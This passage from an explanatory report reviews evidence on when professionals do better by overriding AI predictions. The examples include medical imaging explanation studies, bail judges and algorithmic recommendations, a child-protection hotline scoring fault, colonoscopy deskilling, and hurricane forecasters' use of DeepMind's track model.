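The dispute between replacement and total evidence depends largely on how well people weigh evidence. Someone who weighs it perfectly can't do worse by considering their own reasons, because they will give useless ones no weight. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied didn't, and for some of their cases the model alone was the better choice. The last of Lange's conditions is the riskiest for people who weigh evidence imperfectly, because almost any doctor can think of something that a model plausibly overlooked. For this reason, Meehl wanted somebody to check the doctor's past record.

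### Whether explanations help people spot mistakes

If explanations help doctors recognise bad predictions, they should be most valuable when the model is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an earlier experiment, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Hospital clinicians read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without, according to The Hospitalist.

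A standard model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with working without AI. A model deliberately given a systematic bias lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce the damage. The explanations gave clinicians a chance to notice that the model was flawed, but most evidently didn't benefit from them.

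In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled experiments in which 7,706 participants made decisions using an AI's predictions, with or without explanations. On average, explanations improved performance only slightly, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller.

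*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a small average gain can hide two larger effects. The researchers asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some people also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model, GPT-4V.

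| Shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations simply made people follow the AI more often. Written explanations did better overall because the AI was usually right. If the effects in the table stayed the same, a written explanation would do better than a bare prediction only if the AI was wrong in less than about 42% of cases.

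In one of the photographs, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. The written explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". An uneven shape is a recognised warning sign for melanoma, but harmless moles can have one too. Anyone could see the uneven shape in the photograph, so the explanation gave people little new evidence, even though it made the diagnosis sound better supported.

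Xu and colleagues ran a harder test, in which 153 primary care doctors had to name the skin disease in each photograph. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points for doctors who saw the prediction and its confidence, and by 17.7 points for those who also saw a written explanation. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article from MIT's medical engineering institute, reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. They did in this sample, but the difference between doctors with and without the explanation was not statistically significant. Accuracy with the explanation could plausibly be anywhere from 21 points lower to four points higher than without it.

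Xu and colleagues also conclude that the doctors resisted wrong predictions, because seeing them barely changed the doctors' accuracy. But the doctors were right only about one time in nine to begin with, so their accuracy could not fall much. A wrong prediction could have led them from one wrong diagnosis to another without affecting the score. The researchers found that medical students doing the same task deferred more, which is better evidence that expertise protects people from wrong predictions.

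The larger loss came from correct predictions that the doctors didn't use. The AI's diagnosis was right about 79% of the time. With its help, the doctors' first choice was right about 33% of the time, and one of their top three choices about 60% of the time. Copying the AI's answer would have more than doubled their first-choice accuracy. (They had only a photograph, with no patient to examine and no medical history, so they had unusually little basis for disagreeing.)

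One clear advantage of written explanations was that these doctors' confidence was more closely related to whether they were right. The correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could help a doctor decide when to ask a specialist, even if it doesn't improve the diagnosis.

The experiment also comes close to directly testing whether committing to an answer first protects people from a model's mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion or to see it from the start. Those who saw it from the start later reconsidered their answers with the suggestion hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. However, among doctors given written explanations, the share who missed every case the AI got wrong was 19 percentage points higher in the group that saw the suggestion from the start. This measure is crude, because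 each doctor saw only two or three wrong predictions on average and might have got those cases wrong without the AI.

### Annotated scans

A recent trial on brain scans, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, seems more favourable to explanations. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes how 50 expert radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each looked for bleeding on 50 head scans. They worked without AI, with predictions alone, or with predictions and annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was correct in 80% of cases.

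When the AI was right, annotated predictions increased the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no AI. A clinician who would otherwise be right on 75% of scans would be right on about 85%. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the annotations, because a correct prediction without them would also have helped. It also excludes cases where the AI was wrong. The clinicians rated the annotated predictions as more useful than the plain ones, but people can find an explanation useful without becoming more accurate.

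According to Yesil, clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice. This is partly because the study included four times as many correct predictions as wrong ones, but the imbalance would be similar or greater in a clinic with an accurate model. An annotation that shows a doctor where to look for a small bleed could therefore be valuable even if it didn't help the doctor spot the model's errors. Annotations didn't significantly speed up the work, perhaps because checking them takes time.

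A study with a cleaner comparison found almost no benefit from adding an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase was not significant. The heat map may have helped so little because it highlighted what the neurosurgeons had already seen.

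### Giving pilots information before the decision

All these explanations accompanied an answer. Another approach is to help professionals reach their own answers. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose an airport to divert to in each of three flight simulator scenarios.

Some pilots used a system that recommended up to three airports after an emergency began. Others had continuous support, in which the system highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, at nearby airports throughout the flight but never recommended an airport. A third version combined the two, and a fourth gave only the basic facts. Coloured highlights partly explained the recommendations by showing which criteria each airport met.

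After an engine failure, eight pilots with recommendations considered the first few airports on the system's list, and two came up with options independently of its order. With continuous support, three considered the first few airports and six came up with options independently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous support helped pilots think beyond the system's limits, and that combining it with recommendations led to faster decisions.

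In one scenario, Hamburg airport had closed and the system recommended nearby Hanover, without accounting for the many other planes that would also be heading there. Eight pilots came up with their own options even when they had recommendations, probably partly because the researchers had told everyone that the AI used only the information in the table. A pilot who knows this can tell that the system has left out traffic without understanding how it ranks airports.

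Telling professionals what a model has used isn't always enough. The Danish doctors in Huang and colleagues' experiment knew that the AI tool had already used the dipstick result, and they still counted it twice. The pilots' task may have been easier because they only had to notice that a familiar concern was missing from the table, while the doctors had to work out how much less weight to give the dipstick result. The study of pilots is also small, with about eight pilots per version, and most diversions have no single right answer to score decisions against.

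### Checking the answer itself

Sometimes a professional can test a result directly and needs neither the model's reasons nor its record. The clearest example is in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The day after its release, following several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

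A proof consists entirely of reasons, but nobody could examine this one in the ordinary way. Someone reading a line every second, day and night, would need more than six months. To accept the result, a mathematician has to know that the formal statement really expresses the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking program works. The AI's past mistakes are irrelevant, and so is whether anyone finds the argument convincing. (People who want to understand why the hypothesis is true still need something they can read. A version of 76,000 lines followed five days after the first, and computer checks that Michael Rubinstein describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed it too.)

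An independent check can also show that the experts were wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) compared AI models' answers to 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics with experts' solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have made several mistakes. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. Astra failed on only one problem.

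If the experts had overridden Astra without checking, they would have rejected correct answers. They found their own errors because they could redo the calculation, which a radiologist disputing a shadow on an X-ray often can't do. But the researchers looked again because the answers disagreed, and they would have had no reason to if an expert and Astra had made the same mistake.

Other professions have checks that vary in quality and cost. An engineer can test a design that nobody can explain, and a doctor can order a biopsy. A second radiologist reading the same X-ray is a weaker check, because whatever misled the first may mislead the second. A check is worth its cost only for some patients, so Salim and colleagues offered extra MRI scans only to women with high AI scores.

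A judge deciding on bail has no such test, because the prediction is about what the defendant will do after release.

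## Overrides and outcomes in hospitals, courts and child protection

In live services, radiologists and judges use a tool for months or years, with more cases always waiting, and their mistakes affect real people. Service records can also show what happened after a decision. But researchers seldom control who sees a prediction or when the prediction is wrong. They depend on a hospital agreeing to run a trial, or on luck, such as a court that assigns cases almost at random or a software fault that produces wrong scores.

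### Dividing the work in Swedish breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could identify which mammograms needed both. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to a workflow in which the software first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped radiologists look for cancers in the images.

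In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results, on cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the first row below come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that the new workflow cut radiologists' reading by 44%.

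| | With the software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether the new workflow would miss more cancers. The researchers decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20% in the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The workflow therefore met this limit, but the trial didn't establish that it reduces the rate of these cancers.

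The new workflow found a larger share of cancers mostly because it found more at screening, roughly 75 more with about 53,000 women in each group. Only about 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening, so most of the extra ones would otherwise have gone undetected until at least then. Finding them early may have spared some women a worse disease, but others may have been treated for tumours that would never have harmed them. The position paper favours the explanation that early detection helped, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. If it is right, the double-reading group should have more cancers at later screenings.

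MASAI is strong evidence that a screening service can use software to decide when to use a second radiologist. It is much weaker evidence about overriding. In the software group, the software both sorted the scans and helped radiologists with detection, so the trial can't separate the two effects. It also had no group in which the software decided alone.

By a rough calculation, radiologists cleared most of the women who got the top score of 10. A 44% cut in readings leaves about 112 per 100 women instead of 200, so about one woman in eight had a second reader. In an interim analysis that Sánchez describes, radiologists recalled only 2.2% of the women in the software group. These were not overrides, because a score of 10 was an instruction to get a second opinion, not a recommendation to recall. To study overrides, researchers would need to record what each radiologist thought before and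 after seeing the software's output, then follow the women whose marks the radiologist dismissed.

### Bail judges who see a recommendation

Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm's rankings with the decisions of New York judges who had not seen them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw a recommendation and could override it for any reason.

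One study used 37,855 cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States, heard by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm added up points for facts such as the defendant's age and previous arrests, and recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The recommendations still had some influence on judges, as release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

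A judge may override an algorithm simply because they are more lenient than the people who designed it. To allow for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the alternative was to release the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They counted the option with the lower misconduct rate as better. Misconduct meant that a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested for a new crime.

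This runs into the selective labels problem, because judges had jailed some of those low-scoring defendants. To get around this, the researchers used the court's rota, which gave judges on the same kind of shift a similar mix of cases. Some judges released nearly all the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% if every defendant in the group had been released. The researchers repeated this for other score cut-offs to get an estimate to compare with each judge's record.

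The method works best when some judges release almost everyone, as many in this court did, because the line then doesn't have to extend far beyond the data. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and made the best and worst possible assumptions about the remaining defendants, their main result hardly changed.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm. The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges would have done better by picking at random whom to release. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone.

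The comparisons with chance are less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The 69% could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%, and the difference between 14.7% and 15.9% is within the margin of error on the 14.7%. About six of the 62 judges (10%) beat the algorithm, but the true share could be close to zero or as high as a fifth. A more sophisticated algorithm would have beaten 95% of the judges.

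### What set the better judges apart

The researchers could more reliably estimate how many judges beat the algorithm than identify which ones did. To look for differences between judges, they called a judge "low-skill" if there was at least a 90% chance that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and "high-skill" otherwise. The high-skill group therefore probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm.

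The better judges did not override the algorithm less often. Experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree made no significant difference to whether a judge was in the better group, though former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. Both groups treated the facts the algorithm used in much the same way.

The difference between the better and weaker judges seems to lie in contextual information. Angelova and colleagues modelled each group's release decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than the modelled ones, so whatever else they considered helped them, while the weaker judges' actual decisions led to more.

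Little of this extra information came from meeting the defendant. Judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report included details that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness, the full description of the charges, and warnings from court staff. Weaker judges were more likely than better ones to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports contained warnings, even though the warnings did predict misconduct.

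Weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed. Meehl's broken-leg exception does not cover this reaction, because the new information was about someone else.

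Differences in the conditions judges set may explain part of the gap. Better judges were 9 percentage points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If those measures work, some of the better judges' defendants behaved well because of the help they got, so their behaviour doesn't necessarily show that the judges were better at identifying who was safe to release. Weaker judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail, which makes release depend partly on whether the defendant can pay. They may have expected some of the defendants who were detained to pay and go home.

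Judges' aims beyond those the misconduct rate measures are unlikely to explain most of the gap. The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only arrests for violent crimes or weighted offences by their cost to society.

The findings support Meehl's advice to check an expert's past record before letting them override. Angelova and colleagues divided each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half to predict how the judge's misconduct rate would compare with the algorithm's. Judges whose rate was predicted to be one point worse were, on average, 0.69 points worse in the later half. A court could use such records to decide how much freedom to give each judge to override, although for many judges a reliable figure would require several years of cases.

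Court records also show pressures that are hard to recreate in a laboratory. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The recommendation itself can affect decisions, as well as the prediction behind it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases where judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that a lenient one increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%.

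### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced something close to a planted-error experiment with real families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the county's hotline, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores most reports from 1 to 20 on the risk that a child will be taken into care or that someone will report the family again. If the risk of being taken into care is high enough, the tool labels the report a mandatory investigation, and the call worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

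For some time after the launch, the system wrongly retrieved zeros for some facts in families' records. The researchers later recalculated the scores with the correct facts and found that most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

Workers did particularly well when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since the agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw.

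They did less well when the score was too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that carried the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports that carried it. At lower displayed scores, they showed no clear sign of treating inflated scores differently from correct ones.

The evidence suggests that the workers used the tool but did not rely on it alone. It does not establish that they noticed when the tool had gone wrong. After the tool's launch, they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they treated reports with the same displayed score differently, so they must have learned about the risk that the score missed from something else in the call or the family's file.

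But they could have used that information without noticing anything odd about the score. Suppose a family has a displayed score of 12 but should have scored 19, because the fault left out earlier investigations. A worker sees those investigations in the file and sends someone to the house. The worker may have compared the file with the score and decided the score was wrong, or may have relied on the file and paid little attention to the score. The records contain only the decision, which is the same in both cases.

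Errors in other services may be harder to correct, because these workers could look up the facts that the tool was missing. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the workers had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read a file without a score. Newer staff might depend on the score more. The tool didn't show which facts it had used. The researchers suspect that a list of those facts could have either exposed the fault or persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the file.

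The study also has a limited reference standard. A score is "wrong" if it differs from what the model would have produced with correct inputs, but the model's score for a family can be inaccurate even with correct inputs. Whether the agency opened a case is a useful check, but only for families that were investigated.

The hotline workers and the bail judges faced different tasks, so the two findings don't really conflict. The call workers corrected a model that had been given false information, while most of the judges failed to improve on a model that was working as designed. An expert may be good at the first task and bad at the second, so a study of one provides little evidence about the other.

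### Whether doctors lose the skill to disagree

People who correct a model need some ability to do the job without it, and they may lose that ability if they use the model every day. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Software can mark suspected polyps on the screen during the examination. Polyps that can turn into cancer are called adenomas, and a standard measure of quality is the share of a doctor's colonoscopies that find at least one.

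In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the appointment date determined whether the software was on. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
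|---|---|---|
| Three months before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the detection rate fell by six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less focused and less motivated when it is off.

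The study's main weakness is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel would have helped test the first explanation, but the study has none.

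The last row of the table adds to this doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which similar software raised detection by an average of 8.1 points, yet these doctors found fewer adenomas with the software on than before they had it. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Either the loss of skill was large enough to cancel the software's benefit, or something unrelated to skill lowered detection that winter. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so any decline seems to have involved less dangerous growths.

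Even a real decline might not be entirely bad. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on examining the whole lining of the bowel. They think this becomes dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or misleading, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating.

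Two later studies found no loss of skill. One followed doctors at a single Japanese centre for three years, and their detection rate without the software did not fall. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. They might have improved with three more years of practice anyway. The research team also included developers of the software.

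In the Japanese data, doctors also found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group examined without the software, according to a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial polyps. If so, doctors using it missed more than half of the cancers they would otherwise have found, which is hard to believe. The researchers matched the two groups on recorded characteristics, but the patients may have differed in some other way.

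The second study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), is a Norwegian trial designed to test for lasting effects. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

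| | Before | With software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

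The Norwegian result is compatible with the Polish one because the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without the software, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may occur during use and then fade. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed more often. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the plausible change after removal ranges from a small improvement to a drop of about five percentage points (from 28% to about 23%), which is nearly as large as the drop in Poland.

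## Hurricane forecasters and a model that often beats them

Unlike a bail judge, a hurricane forecaster finds out within days which prediction was right. The US National Hurricane Center publishes its forecast before the storm arrives and keeps the forecasts that models made at the same time. Afterwards, researchers can measure how far each forecast was from the storm's actual path.

Forecasters have had AI models to consult since 2025, so the official forecast now comes from experts with the model. These scores therefore lack one of the three arms, experts alone, and give only weak evidence on whether the model improves the forecasters' predictions.

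### How the Center makes a forecast

Every six hours during a storm, the Center forecasts the storm's position and top wind speed at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. Forecasters have about three hours to prepare each forecast, according to *Forecast Verification Report*, the Center's review of its 2025 season (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Some of the models they depend on aren't ready in time. For example, the latest run of the main American weather model finishes about an hour after the forecast goes out, so forecasters take the previous run and shift it to start from the storm's current position.

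Forecasters also use consensus aids, which combine the forecasts of several models. The simplest aids average them. A more elaborate one, HCCA, gives more weight to models that have done well and is designed to correct their usual errors. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes such corrected aids as the guidance forecasters rely on most.

Physics-based and AI models both start from the current state of the atmosphere. Physics-based models solve equations for how it will change, while AI models apply patterns learned from decades of past weather. AI models run much faster, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, and they tend to make different errors, so the two kinds are useful together. The Center worked with Google DeepMind on an AI hurricane model. The scores below are for the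 average of the many forecasts the DeepMind model produces in each run.

### The scores for 2025

Track error is the distance between the predicted position and the storm's position in the Center's final reconstruction of its path. Cangialosi and colleagues give these average track errors for 2025, in nautical miles (one is about 1.15 ordinary miles):

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
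|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 34.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 46.7 | 42.0 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues say the model "slightly outperformed" the Center in the Atlantic up to three days ahead. That seems an understatement, since the model's errors were 15% to 18% smaller at one to three days. In the eastern Pacific, its errors were 27% smaller at four days and 22% smaller at five.

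The picture for wind speed is different. These are the average errors in knots:

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 24 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 36 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| 48 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| 60 | 14.1 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| 72 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
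| 96 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| 120 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

The forecasters and the model were about equally accurate in the Atlantic. In the eastern Pacific, the model's errors were larger than the forecasters' at every forecast range, by 8% to 27%.

The sample is effectively smaller than the number of forecasts, because two forecasts for the same storm, made six hours apart, will often be wrong in the same way. The Atlantic comparison includes 193 forecasts at 12 hours but only 59 at five days, and they come from about 11 storms because the model wasn't available for the season's first two. The storm paths used to score the forecasts are also inexact. The Center's staff smooth the final path by judgement, which can put a storm five or ten miles from where it was at a given hour. That error could easily obscure the gap of 0.8 nautical miles at 12 hours in the Atlantic, though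 not the gap of 15 at three days.

Raw errors also depend on how difficult the season was. The Center's three-day wind forecasts for the Atlantic were 45% further off in 2025 than in the previous five years, which sounds like a bad year for the forecasters. To allow for difficulty, the Center compares its errors with those of a simple formula that knows how past storms behaved and what this one is doing now, but nothing about the surrounding atmosphere:

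skill = (formula's error − forecast's error) / formula's error.

In 2025 the formula's three-day error was 31.6 knots and the Center's was 15.8, a skill of 50%. In the previous five years the errors were 19.2 and 10.9 knots, a skill of 43%. The forecasters' skill improved even though their error was larger, in a year when many storms strengthened unusually fast.

By the same measure, the Center's skill at predicting tracks three days ahead rose from 68.5% in 2020–2024 to 75.6% in 2025 in the eastern Pacific, and from 69.6% to 71.0% in the Atlantic. AI models may have helped, since 2025 was the first season with them, but skill varies from year to year, and other models and observations may also have improved.

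### The second season

Choosing the best of a dozen models in hindsight partly rewards luck. The 2025 scores alone therefore overstate how good DeepMind's model is, because nobody could have known at the start of that season that it would win. The 2026 season is a better test because forecasters had a favourite by then.

James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, has been scoring the 2026 forecasts during the season. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, reported Franklin's preliminary figures in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Up to 6 September, across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's model had smaller track errors than the official forecast, by as much as 30% at five days. It was about level with the forecasters on wind speed, where HCCA did best. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All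 AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reported that DeepMind's model was still ahead on track in mid-October.

So the lead was not just luck, and it persisted after forecasters had learned how good the model was and begun to rely on it. In August, for example, the National Hurricane Center put its forecast track for Iselle, a weakening storm, closest to DeepMind's. If forecasters had copied the model every time, they would have matched its track scores.

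### Hurricane Isaias

Isaias formed in the southern Gulf on Tuesday 6 October 2026. In its *Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1* (2026), the National Hurricane Center issued no coastal watches but told people on the northern Gulf Coast to monitor the storm. Physics-based models tended to predict a slower, weaker storm heading for Louisiana or Mississippi, while AI models tended to predict a faster, stronger one heading for Alabama or the Florida Panhandle.

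Early on Wednesday, the official track led to the area around Mobile, Alabama, according to Atmostorm's *Tropical Storm Isaias* (2026). At 10 am local time, the forecasters moved the track east. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that the new track was still west of the DeepMind and HCCA tracks.

The forecasters went further with the warnings than with the track, issuing coastal watches that morning because of the faster, stronger predictions on the eastern side. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 4* (2026) set a hurricane watch from Bay St. Louis in Mississippi to Indian Pass in Florida, covering much of the coast that either group of models had indicated was at risk.

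By 4 am on Thursday the models still disagreed, and the forecasters left their track almost unchanged. They gave their reasons in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026). An area of high pressure building westward near the Bahamas and a trough of low pressure deepening over Texas would together turn the storm north. This didn't settle which group of models had the turn right, so the forecasters leaned on DeepMind's model and HCCA because these had been "our best performing track guidance this year".

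Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, at about 8:30 pm local time on Friday, with winds of 105 mph. The positions listed in Thursday's forecast imply a landfall close to the Alabama–Florida border, about 65 miles west of Destin and roughly an hour later than it happened. That error was slightly larger than the Center's 2025 average for forecasts made that far ahead.

Lowry reports that DeepMind's model forecast landfall closest to Destin and, three days ahead, predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The main European and American physics-based systems put landfall too far west and at least a day late. These comparisons are also preliminary, and come from HurriLab, a company founded by Wallace Hogsett, who previously led the Center's adoption of AI models.

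Forecasters would therefore have drawn a better track if they had deferred to the model completely, but it is less clear that this would have made anyone on the coast safer. Destin was well inside the hurricane watch from Wednesday morning, more than two days before landfall, even though the official track pointed to Alabama.

The forecasters predicted Isaias's strength well. On Thursday morning they forecast winds of 105 mph for early Friday afternoon, and the storm had winds of that speed when it made landfall that evening. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that Michael Brennan, the Center's director, said its blended forecast beat DeepMind's model on strength. But that advantage can't have come from Thursday morning's forecast of how fast Isaias would strengthen, because the forecasters had kept it close to the model's.

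### A steadier forecast for Hawaii

Hurricane Lowell passed close to the Hawaiian islands of Kauai and Niihau in September 2026. Over the three days before its closest approach, its expected path moved well to the east. DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors for Lowell than the official forecast or any other model. But the model's early predictions jumped back and forth, while the Center's moved gradually east. Local 10 quotes Franklin as saying that the official forecast "homed in" on the track faster than DeepMind's model and had steadier timing.

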